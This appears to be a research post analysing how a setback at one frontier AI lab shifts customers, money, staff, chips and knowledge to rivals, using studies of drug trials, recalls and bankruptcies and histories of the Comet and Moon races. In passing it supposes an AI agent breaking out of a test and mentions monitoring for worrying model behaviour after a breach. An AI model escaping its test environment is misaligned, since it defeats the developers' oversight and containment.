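A dispute in early 2026 moved customers in both directions at once between Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Talks broke down on Friday 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that usually applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*). Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

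OpenAI gained the government work, but not immediately. Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that, until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run on the Pentagon's classified cloud. Hegseth allowed six months for the handover, and American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran when the formal notice arrived. The contract was also small. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.56 billion in the second quarter, and the contract's full value is less than 2% of that.

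Anthropic could have lost far more business because of the label. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A lawyer quoted by Fiegerman, Metz and Torrence in *Pentagon casts cloud of doubt over Anthropic's AI business prospects* called this "a death blow". The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei read it as barring contractors from using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon work but allowing them to use it for anything else. Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Microsoft kept selling Claude. In September an appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

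Consumers, by contrast, moved away from ChatGPT and toward Claude. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower (2026), and Claude's app reached first place in Apple's American store. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that more than a million people were signing up each day. But *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (TBPN Digest, 2026) noted on 9 March that ChatGPT was back in first place, so Claude held the position for nine days at most.

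The store's chart ranks new downloads. Actual use changed for longer, as estimates in Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, show:

| Month in 2026 | Claude's share of daily users of chatbot apps in the US | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | about 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

It is hard to tell how much of this the dispute caused. In its March brief, Apptopia credited Claude's rise mainly to a better product and to advertising, since the app had been climbing since late January. But Claude's largest monthly gain came later, in March, when its daily users rose by 167%, so the dispute may have contributed more than Apptopia suggested. ChatGPT's losses are weaker evidence of the dispute's effect, because it lost about as much share in February, almost all of it before the talks collapsed, as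 it did in March.

The anger at OpenAI also seems to have faded by April. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. OpenAI had more than doubled its users in under a year, so the April figure is roughly what growth alone would produce.

New customers did not immediately help Anthropic build better models, because customers use chips as well as pay for them. Amodei said revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for ten. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), he links this growth to the usage limits that had frustrated customers. Anthropic seems to have limited its customers' use of chips rather than its researchers'. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows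 most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year before. More users also generate more examples of real tasks, which a lab can train on if its terms allow. Apart from providing this data, customers can speed up a lab's research only when their money has bought more computing power.

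### Money

Money takes a long time to become computing power. The lab signs a contract, and its supplier then has to obtain chips, a building and a connection to the power grid before engineers can install anything. Anthropic told investors that it had bought the capacity it was using 12 to 18 months ahead. Its larger contracts, as Tom's Hardware lists them, show how far into the future a lab has to buy:

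| Supplier | Amount | When the capacity arrives | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | All of it by December 2026 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | No, except on default |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
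| Google and others, for Google's AI chips | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

A rival that won customers during a six-week pause would therefore receive the resulting chips about a year after the pause ended. Even an exceptionally fast supplier would not deliver before the pause was over. Musk's company, for example, took 122 days to build its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to The Tech Capital (2026).

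Paying more does not shorten the wait by much, because the shortage is physical. Most of the world's capacity for making advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors about slow power connections and possible shortages of data-centre equipment. Some suppliers are also competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs". If every lab is already buying all it can get, an extra billion dollars spent by one of them mostly raises prices or takes chips from another.

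Anthropic's accounts suggest that a lack of cash did not hold it back. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it also owed $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September under contracts it had already signed, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. Even so, for several months it had more money than it could convert into computing power, while it was turning away customers' requests.

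A developer with money can get more computing power quickly if another company already has working machines to rent out. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected to have them within a month. SpaceX's own lab kept a separate supercomputer, and Dataconomy quotes SpaceX's explanation that the deal made money from "unused compute capacity". Dataconomy puts the price at $1.25 billion a month, which means OpenAI's entire Pentagon contract would pay for about five days.

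A lab can also buy short-term capacity from cloud companies, though Anthropic says this usually costs more per unit. Neither option adds to the number of chips in the world, but either may still speed up the field if the chips were idle or if the new user is closer to the frontier than the old one. In the longer run, higher revenue leads to more chips, as suppliers build more factories and power plants. The revenue that rivals gain therefore has little effect during a pause of weeks but could have a large effect during a two-year setback.

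### Staff

Staff can move to a rival much faster than data centres can. California courts refuse to enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from one lab and start at another within days.

OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff in November 2023. Its board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. OpenAI agreed to take Altman back within five days of dismissing him, and the mass departure did not happen.

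Microsoft was an unusually good destination because it already ran the computers OpenAI used and had rights to its technology. The staff could have resumed much of the same work there. A smaller lab could not have found chips for 700 new researchers that week. The employees also had a financial reason to want OpenAI restored, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at around $86 billion. Their threat shows how quickly staff can organise a move, but it is poor evidence that they would spread out among competitors after a setback.

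Some senior people did leave later. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had voted against Altman, left in May 2024 and founded his own company. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, joined Anthropic that month, and co-founder John Schulman followed in August. These departures came months after the crisis and had several causes. The Pentagon deal of 2026 had an even smaller visible effect. At least one OpenAI employee left for Anthropic, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*.

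After Llama 4's weak reception in April 2025, staff moved from rival labs to Meta, the company that had been set back. Besides buying into Scale AI, Zuckerberg spent that summer recruiting from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI. Meta could afford this because its advertising business makes large profits however well its models perform. A lab that depended on selling its models would have had less to offer recruits after a weak release.

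High pay did not persuade everyone to move. Rivals offered Anthropic's employees between $100 million and $500 million each, and Amodei told investors that "we lost two employees to Meta". He had an obvious interest in telling them this, but it fits a plausible pattern in which a technical failure gives a rich lab a reason to hire, while a loss of trust makes it harder for any lab to recruit people who care about what went wrong.

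Hiring is more likely than extra sales to make the receiving lab's models better, because good researchers can improve training on the chips it already has. But Meta closed much of its gap with the leaders only in August 2026, more than a year after its hiring spree, and it had also spent heavily on computers. In the meantime, its gains did not directly advance the frontier. If the people it hired would otherwise have improved the best models at OpenAI, the frontier may have advanced a little more slowly. The larger effect could come later, since in several of the patent-race models firms work harder once a follower gets close.

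### Chips

A paused lab usually has other uses for its chips, and while it keeps using them, rivals gain none. During its August 2026 pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources to safety. Safety work can use a lot of computing power; OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

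A pause may even help the paused lab keep its customers. Anthropic says that demand for Claude consistently exceeds its available computing power. If it moved chips from a postponed training run to serving customers, it could relax its usage limits and take business from labs still training at full speed.

Anthropic also has little reason to hand chips back, because it has to pay for most of them anyway. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (International Business Times UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80% of it whatever happened. This supports using Loury's patent-race model for the larger decisions.

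The fixed bills become dangerous if revenue falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic is bound by its compute commitments. At first, losing customers would free chips for research. On figures for early 2026, losing a third of customer usage would free up to 9% of Anthropic's computing power, and its next model might arrive slightly sooner. A lab that kept losing revenue would eventually have to rent out its chips or default on its contracts, and rivals wouldn't gain much until then.

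The SpaceX contract is the main exception. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. That is more than a third of the yearly cost that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic gave up that capacity during a long pause, SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab, could use the chips for training or rent them to someone else almost immediately.

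Chips ordered for a data centre that hasn't been built yet may never reach a rival. Developers finance construction on the strength of the tenant's promise to pay, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. If the tenant withdrew, another lab might take its place and get the building sooner than if it had started afresh, which would shift market share between labs. But if lenders had become nervous about AI in general, the developer might never build it, and the whole field would slow down.

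A developer that takes over working chips may not train on them. The number of chips Anthropic took over at Colossus 1 was at least in the same range as the number OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, ignoring differences between types of chip. But Amodei said the purpose of the deal was to raise subscribers' usage limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), and Anthropic doubled some of those limits the same day. Anthropic shares its computing power across all its work, so the deal may have freed other chips for research, but the visible result was that it could sell more use of its existing models.

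### Knowledge

Unlike customers, money, staff and chips, knowledge can pass to a rival without the first lab losing it. This is why, in Grossman and Shapiro's model, a setback can bring the breakthrough forward if it gives the follower the leader's result.

Labs in trouble mostly publish knowledge about safety and security. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described how it was isolating its research systems, removing standing access rights and trying to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. A competitor could copy these measures within weeks and perhaps avoid an accident of its own. It would then lose less time to its own reviews, which slightly weakens the shared-cost argument. But it would learn almost nothing about training a more capable model.

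A company can reveal more by explaining why it is being careful. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased Astra model might meet its own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Rivals thus learned roughly how capable the model was before they could test it. A lab that had doubted such a model was possible yet would have had a new reason to speed up its work or to worry.

Competitors could learn more from technical failures. Anthropic warns investors that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and a failed run can waste weeks or months. A rival that knew which approach had failed could avoid repeating it, much as a drug company can learn from a competitor's failed trial. But labs have no duty to explain failed training runs, and outsiders usually see only the product. Meta let anyone download two of the Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth.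 Researchers elsewhere could measure what the smaller models did badly, but they had to guess which training decisions were responsible.

Departing staff can fill in those gaps. Trade-secret law forbids them to take documents or code, but it is much harder to stop an experienced engineer from warning a new employer off an idea that wasted three months at the old one. Such warnings may be the most useful thing a recruit brings, and the new employer benefits as soon as somebody asks for advice. Knowledge can also pass through suppliers. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies it rents from can see how much computing power it needs and could use that information in their own strategies as competitors.

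A delayed release also withholds knowledge. Until a model is available, rivals can't train on its outputs, test its weaknesses or see that a new method works. ChinaTalk estimates that such help halves the gap between Chinese and American labs, which suggests that it matters a good deal to imitators. If a leading American lab held back a finished model for three months, imitators would have to wait for its outputs, and the lab's lead over them might grow. If the lab postponed training instead, imitators would be affected only later, because they could keep learning from models already on sale.

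## Studies of how firms respond to a rival's failure

A competitor's failure may give a firm a reason to continue, because it now has less competition, and also a reason to stop, if the failure shows that a method both firms use doesn't work. AI labs have had too few setbacks for anyone to measure which effect matters more, but economists have measured both in older industries, in some cases with thousands of observations.

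### Failures that cast doubt on a shared approach

Drug companies have to register their clinical trials, and failures usually become public, so researchers can see what competitors did next. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. A project is one drug for one disease. Two projects share a market if they treat the same disease, and a technology if their drugs act in the same way on the same molecule in the body.

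Krieger asked whether a company became more likely to abandon its own project in the six months after a competitor abandoned one. He compared these projects with others of the same age, for the same disease, whose companies had received no such news recently.

| What the competitor's failed project had in common | Projects that ever received such news | Change in the rate of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
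| Same disease and same technology | 11% | 109% higher |
| Same technology, different disease | 43% | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different technology | 95% | No significant change |

Companies abandoned about 1.2% of active projects in an average quarter. Doubling that rate gives about 2.5%, so the great majority of projects continued even after the kind of failure most closely related to them.

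A failure in the first row also removes a competitor, which should encourage a company to continue, but the discouraging news evidently outweighed that incentive. Krieger thinks such a failure is more informative because doctors will accept a side effect when treating one disease but not another. He also suggests that managers may pay more attention to a failure so close to their own work.

In spring 2018, for example, Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and mentioned epacadostat's failure when explaining why. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of an IDO drug it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

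The main difficulty is that similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason, without one company learning from another. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects that were probably too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and he also left out projects close to the end of a trial. The results hardly changed, so coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

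Companies reacted less to competitors' failures once they had good evidence of their own. Competitors' failures in phase II had no observed effect on projects in phase III, the last stage before approval. A failure in a different disease had much less effect when many other companies were still testing the same technology, perhaps because more results were still to come.

A company that abandons a project isn't necessarily slowing down, because it can spend the money on something better. Krieger estimates very roughly that, if companies had not learned from competitors, they would have ended 129 fewer projects and kept trials going for 1,683 more quarters in total. He estimates that this learning redirected more than $2 billion. Competitors' failures probably helped the field advance faster if the abandoned drugs would never have worked, but patients lost useful treatments if some of them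 would have. Krieger's estimates can't show which happened more often.

### Failures that only weaken a competitor

When a rival's drug for the same disease failed but used a different technology, the failure mainly meant that a company had one competitor fewer. On average, this didn't change how likely the company was to drop its own project. But where fewer companies than usual were working on the disease, the remaining ones became less likely to drop theirs. Losing one of two competitors improves a company's prospects much more than losing one of twenty. However, a company that keeps a project going isn't necessarily working on it faster.

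Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, come closer to measuring speed. They used FDA records on medical devices from 2003 to 2015, which include 16,456 applications for incremental devices (similar to products already approved) and 191 for major new ones. They estimated how recalls over the previous two years affected the time until a firm's next application. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and between products, and for changes from year to year.

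A recall is usually weaker evidence than a failed trial that a technology doesn't work. The device is already on sale, often alongside many similar ones, so the fault is more likely to lie with one manufacturer. When Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators in 2005, nobody had reason to doubt that defibrillators work. Guidant did not submit its next one for approval until six years later, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in quick succession.

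On average, firms submitted an incremental device every 160 days. If a firm's own recalls rose by one standard deviation (about 32 recalls), its next application came 76 days later. If its rivals' recalls rose by one standard deviation (about 422), its next application came 42 days sooner.

Both figures are probably too large. Ball and colleagues calculated them by extending the effect of a 1% change in a straight line, but in their model each additional recall has a smaller effect than the one before. Following the model's curve from the average number of recalls gives a delay of a little under 40 days and a speed-up of about 28 days.

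A recall by one rival brings a firm's next application forward by only about a tenth of a day, but a typical firm has many rivals. Rivals' recalls outnumbered a firm's own by about 26 to one, so each firm had roughly 26 rivals of its own size. Together, those rivals would gain 2.6 days from one recall, and the recalling firm would lose 2.3. On these figures, a recall changes who submits new devices but hardly affects how many the industry submits. That resembles a shift in share with little change in the field's pace, although incremental devices by definition don't advance the frontier much.

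For major devices, one recall by a rival in the same product category was associated with an application 29 days sooner, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 191 applications. The total number of rivals' recalls had no statistically significant effect on applications for major devices. Ball and colleagues also report that firms responded most in markets with few competitors, which would make the result more relevant to AI, but the table of estimates is missing from their 2019 draft.

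The later version, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, finds that rivals' recalls sped up only publicly traded firms and firms with a broad range of products, by more than two weeks for each standard deviation. This might be because such firms have more people and money to redirect. In the 2019 draft, though, the estimates for incremental devices were almost the same for broad and narrow firms (−0.054 and −0.046), so the difference may depend on how the researchers set up the comparison.

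An earlier application doesn't prove that a firm developed its device faster. A firm with an almost finished product may have filed the paperwork sooner, much as an AI lab can release a model early without having trained it any faster. Recalls and applications may also both increase when a product area becomes busy for a few years, even if neither causes the other. Ball and colleagues checked whether a firm's own applications led to its later recalls and found no significant effect, but this check doesn't cover recalls by rivals.

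Firms can also respond to a rival's recall by redirecting their sales effort instead of developing new products. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* (2017) considers markets that depend heavily on sales staff, where one company's recall may reduce demand for every similar product. Competitors might then be too busy defending their existing products to bring new ones forward.

### What bankruptcies do to rivals' value and borrowing

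Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, tested whether investors expect a firm's bankruptcy to help or hurt its competitors. Competitors' shares should rise if the trouble is peculiar to the bankrupt firm, because they can take its customers, but fall if the trouble reflects a problem across the industry. Using American data from 1970 to 1989, Lang and Stulz found that a bankruptcy announcement lowered the value of competitors' shares by an average of 1%, with larger competitors weighted more heavily.

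The fall was larger in two kinds of industry:

- Those where firms had a lot of debt. A fall in sales is more dangerous for an indebted firm, because it still has to make the same payments to its lenders.
- Those where the shares of the bankrupt firm and its competitors usually moved together. This suggests that the same conditions affected all of them.

A bankruptcy can help rivals instead of hurting them if the market is concentrated. According to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, Lang and Stulz found that competitors in concentrated industries can gain from a bankruptcy. When a few firms make most of an industry's sales, each survivor can expect a larger share of the bankrupt firm's business. The rivals best placed to benefit are those with few competitors and little debt.

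Banks seem to reason similarly. They charged companies higher interest rates, relative to a benchmark, on loans agreed or renegotiated in the two years around a competitor's bankruptcy. The increase was especially large in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies and smaller in concentrated industries. So one firm's failure can make borrowing more expensive for its rivals, as in the shared-cost argument, though weak demand for the industry's products could also cause both the bankruptcy and the higher rates.

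In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found that surviving airlines' shares rose after a competitor announced bankruptcy, while surviving railroads' shares fell. They attribute the difference to market structure and doubt that contagion explains it. Two industries are too few to establish this, since airlines and railroads differ in many other ways.

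None of these studies measures how fast firms developed new products. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a firm that has lost its main competitor might earn more while doing less research. If rivals' shares rose after a setback, that would be good evidence that investors expected them to gain from it, but progress at the frontier could still speed up or slow down.

### Whether followers work harder than leaders

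A setback can also matter by changing which firm is ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, compared leaders and followers among computer disk drive makers. The race was fairly clear because the company whose drive stored the most data in a given space could take significant market share from rivals.

Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more. He tried to rule out other explanations by controlling for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker when there were many entrants and when firms made drives for their own products, presumably because a firm in either situation had less reason to watch one particular competitor.

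The finding is consistent with Reinganum's theory that a leader gains less from a new product because the product replaces sales of its existing one. It fits less well with models in which a firm that falls behind gives up. If it held for AI, a leader that dropped to second place would work harder and the new leader might relax a little. The frontier could then advance faster or more slowly, because a follower's improvements don't advance it until the follower takes the lead.

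Lerner compares firms in different positions rather than observing how one firm reacts to a competitor's bad luck. Product cycles could also explain some of the pattern, because a company that has just introduced a record-breaking drive is unlikely to have another ready the next year, even if its engineers are working as hard as before.

In 1994, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined whether drug companies that appeared to be racing each other really were. Krieger cites them among the scholars who argue that firms innovate faster when they can absorb what others disclose. If they are right, a firm's failure may deprive its rivals of useful results.

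Krieger's evidence suggests that drug companies both race and learn from each other. He describes clinical trials as a race because patents are running out and waiting is expensive. But projects with more competitors using the same technology were about 24% more likely to end at any given point in phase II. He infers that companies start riskier projects when they expect to learn from other companies' trials. Such a company might become more cautious if its competitors stopped, even though it would have a better chance of finishing first.

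### How far the pattern applies to AI labs

In these industries, firms tended to retreat when a rival's failure cast doubt on something they also relied on. Otherwise they carried on, and in a few cases they may have sped up. AI labs sell similar products and train them by similar methods, so a failure at one may resemble the kind that doubled the rate at which drug companies abandoned projects in Krieger's data. However, a drug company that drops one project still develops other drugs, and the equivalent for an AI lab is to drop a particular training method. Doing so need not slow the lab's overall progress and could even speed it up.

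Krieger expects his approach to suit industries where competitors can see each other's actions and results. AI labs rarely explain their failed training runs, and rivals learn less from a weak product such as Llama 4 when it combines many technologies. Labs that already had better models than Llama 4 had good evidence that their own methods worked, so, like the drug companies in phase III, they had little reason to change their plans.

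An accident could also cast doubt on a shared approach by showing that it is dangerous, as a drug safety failure can. Krieger cites a review of 142 projects at AstraZeneca in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's intended biological target. Other drugs aimed at the same target might well have the same problem. The other half came from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which a different drug might avoid.

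When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the developer's rivals face the same uncertainty. The cause may be a training method they all use or a badly isolated computer at one lab. They also have less reason to retreat than a drug company would, because a regulator can refuse to approve an unsafe drug, whereas an AI lab may still be able to sell a model after an accident. The drug results would be a better guide to how AI labs respond if regulators could block AI models as easily.

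Rivals learn the least about the technology when a developer chooses to pause. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so a rival that believed him would learn mainly that a competitor would be late. The closest comparison is a drug company that loses one of its few competitors to a failure in a different technology. Such companies became less likely to drop their own projects, but no leading lab was about to give up anyway. A failed drug project is also usually gone for good, while Anthropic planned to resume in six weeks. We should expect rivals to respond less to a pause than to a permanent exit, and even device makers responded very little to a single recall.

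The bankruptcy studies support opposite predictions for AI labs. A few labs dominate the frontier, so each could gain a lot if another failed. But the labs have also committed to fixed payments for computing power, which are similar to debt. If one lab's collapse made customers doubt AI in general, its rivals would lose revenue while their bills stayed the same, and they might have to cut research. If customers blamed only the failed lab, the same bills would give rivals a strong reason to compete for its customers.

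Lerner's result is also difficult to apply to AI. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether the rewards for innovation in AI are similar enough to produce the same pattern. The small number of leading labs makes this more plausible, since the disk-drive race was clearest when there were few entrants. But Google and Meta put their models into their own products, and Anthropic uses unreleased models in its research. Firms that made drives for themselves showed the pattern less strongly, so labs like these may pay less attention to who is ahead than a company that earns all its revenue from selling access to its models.

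These results are all averages, and an average over thousands of drug projects or device applications is a poor guide to what three or four labs will do. One chief executive's view of the danger, or one lab's shortage of chips, could easily matter more than the typical response.

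## Technology races in which one side was set back

Some technology races, like the one in AI, have had only two or three serious competitors. There are too few such races for useful averages, but their histories often show what one competitor was planning before another was set back, and whether it changed its plans afterwards.

### The Comet and the American jets

The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers for the airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. It flew about 55% faster than advanced propeller airliners. In 1953 the magazine Popular Mechanics estimated Britain's lead in jet airliners at three to five years.

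Three Comets then broke up in the air within a year, killing 99 people. Investigators blamed a violent thunderstorm for the first crash, near Calcutta in May 1953. The second Comet crashed off Elba on 10 January 1954, in good weather. BOAC grounded its fleet while de Havilland modified every part it thought might have failed. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later, a third Comet crashed near Naples. The British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and no Comet carried paying passengers again until October 1958.

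A longer first grounding of the Comet might have saved the 21 people who died near Naples, but it probably wouldn't have saved de Havilland much time. The design was flawed, so the company would have had to rebuild the aircraft no matter when investigators found the problem.

The flaw was a weakness to metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack a structure that could bear any one of them. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, but according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the result misled its engineers because they used a section of cabin that they had already pumped up to twice its working pressure. This overload made the metal at the corners of the windows more resistant to fatigue, so the section lasted for about 16,000 simulated flights. The aircraft that crashed near Elba and Naples had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised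 flights.

Other experts could have made de Havilland's mistake. The company believed that a cabin able to survive double its working pressure would not fail from fatigue, and Britain's airworthiness board and "other expert opinion" agreed, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The government published these findings, so competitors could read in detail what had gone wrong.

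Boeing's jet programme was well under way by then. Its president had watched the Comet fly in 1950, and its board approved a $16 million prototype in April 1952, just before the Comet's first commercial flight. Boeing rolled the finished prototype out of the factory five weeks after the Naples crash, while the cause was still unknown. Boeing therefore decided to build the aircraft in response to the Comet's progress and the prospect of selling jet tankers to the US Air Force.

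There is also little sign that Boeing hurried after the Comet was grounded. Its 707 entered service on 26 October 1958, more than four years after the prototype first flew and three weeks after the redesigned Comet 4 began crossing the Atlantic. Douglas, which had also started work on a jet in 1952, announced the DC-8 in June 1955 and delivered it to airlines in 1959. The FAA says the Comet's grounding opened the door to other manufacturers. That is true of the market, but they took years to get their jets into service.

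Boeing and Douglas did win customers. The American airline Pan Am had ordered the planned Comet 3, and in October 1955 it ordered jets from both companies. De Havilland eventually delivered 76 Comet 4s, while Boeing built 1,010 aircraft of the 707 family and Douglas built 556 DC-8s. But the 707 was larger, faster and cheaper to run than the Comet. BOAC itself agreed to buy 707s in 1956, two years before its first Comet 4 arrived. De Havilland would probably have lost most of the long-distance market by the early 1960s even without the accidents, but they deprived it of a few years in which it would have had that market almost to itself.

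Witnesses disagree about how much Boeing learned from the Comet. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled that people from Boeing and Douglas privately admitted the same thing would have happened to them. Boeing's test pilot, Tex Johnston, wrote that its engineers had chosen a thicker skin, with titanium strips to stop cracks, months before anyone understood the Comet's weakness. Each man had a reason to defend his company. The first production 707 flew almost three years after the inquiry reported, so Boeing had time to use the findings whether or not it needed them. From July 1956, British rules also required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

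Air travel got slower for a while because no jet airliner was in regular service anywhere from April 1954 until September 1956, when the Soviet Union introduced the Tupolev Tu-104. Western airlines had to wait two more years. Without the Comet accidents, larger Comets might have been crossing the Atlantic a year or two before 1958, and the American jets would probably have arrived at about the same time as they did.

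### Two fatal accidents in the Moon race

In 1967 both sides in the race to the Moon had fatal accidents within three months of each other. On 27 January, a cabin fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had planned to launch them on 21 February. After the fire, it redesigned the spacecraft, and the first crewed Apollo flight launched on 11 October 1968, almost 20 months later than planned.

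NASA announced the fire, so the Soviet Union knew about it immediately. On 23 April it launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. The parachutes failed on his return and he died in the crash. Officials cancelled the launch of a second Soyuz, which was supposed to dock with his. Its parachute probably had the same fault, so the cancellation probably saved its three cosmonauts. The next Soviet crew flew 18 months later.

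The Soviets rushed Soyuz 1 for reasons other than the American delay. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, and political leaders wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. Engineers had been preparing the docking flight since before the Apollo 1 fire. Two uncrewed tests had failed in late 1966, and in February 1967 a third spacecraft came back with a hole burnt through its heat shield. The fire gave Soviet managers a chance to slow down and fix these problems without falling behind, but they didn't take it.

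NASA did not speed up after Soyuz 1 either, because it could not fly a crew until it had redesigned its own spacecraft. Meanwhile, it kept working on everything else. The Saturn V rocket first flew in November 1967, and the lunar module, the craft that would land, flew without a crew in January 1968. The lunar module was late for reasons unrelated to the fire, so the fire probably delayed the landing of July 1969 by much less than 20 months. Some veterans of the programme have argued that the fire helped, because it made NASA fix a badly built spacecraft before one failed on the way to the Moon.

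In August 1968, NASA's managers changed their plans and decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, mainly because the lunar module wasn't ready. They also had intelligence that the Soviets might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. If the rivalry made NASA hurry, it was because the Soviets were making progress, as we would expect if the two sides' efforts were strategic complements.

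Neither side could learn much from the other's accident. The American astronauts had been sitting in pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely, while Soviet spacecraft used ordinary air. A tangled parachute on a Soyuz was no reason to doubt the ones on Apollo. The one Soviet failure that bore directly on NASA's work happened in 1961, when a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet Union kept the accident secret until 1986. Knowing about it might not have saved the Apollo crew, since American researchers had already had oxygen fires of their own.

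Without Komarov's death, the Soviets might have sent a crew around the Moon sooner, perhaps even before Apollo 8, but they probably would not have landed first. Their landing programme depended on the N1 rocket, which failed on both launches before the American landing and never flew successfully.

### The German bomb programme

The United States was leading the race to build an atomic bomb when it learned that its main rival, Germany, had dropped out. Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb effort, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. German scientists had begun organised work in April 1939, but in 1942 the German army concluded that they would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The German scientists continued with a much smaller effort to build a reactor.

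The Americans had no firm evidence of this for more than two years. In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The following spring the mission dismantled the Germans' last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

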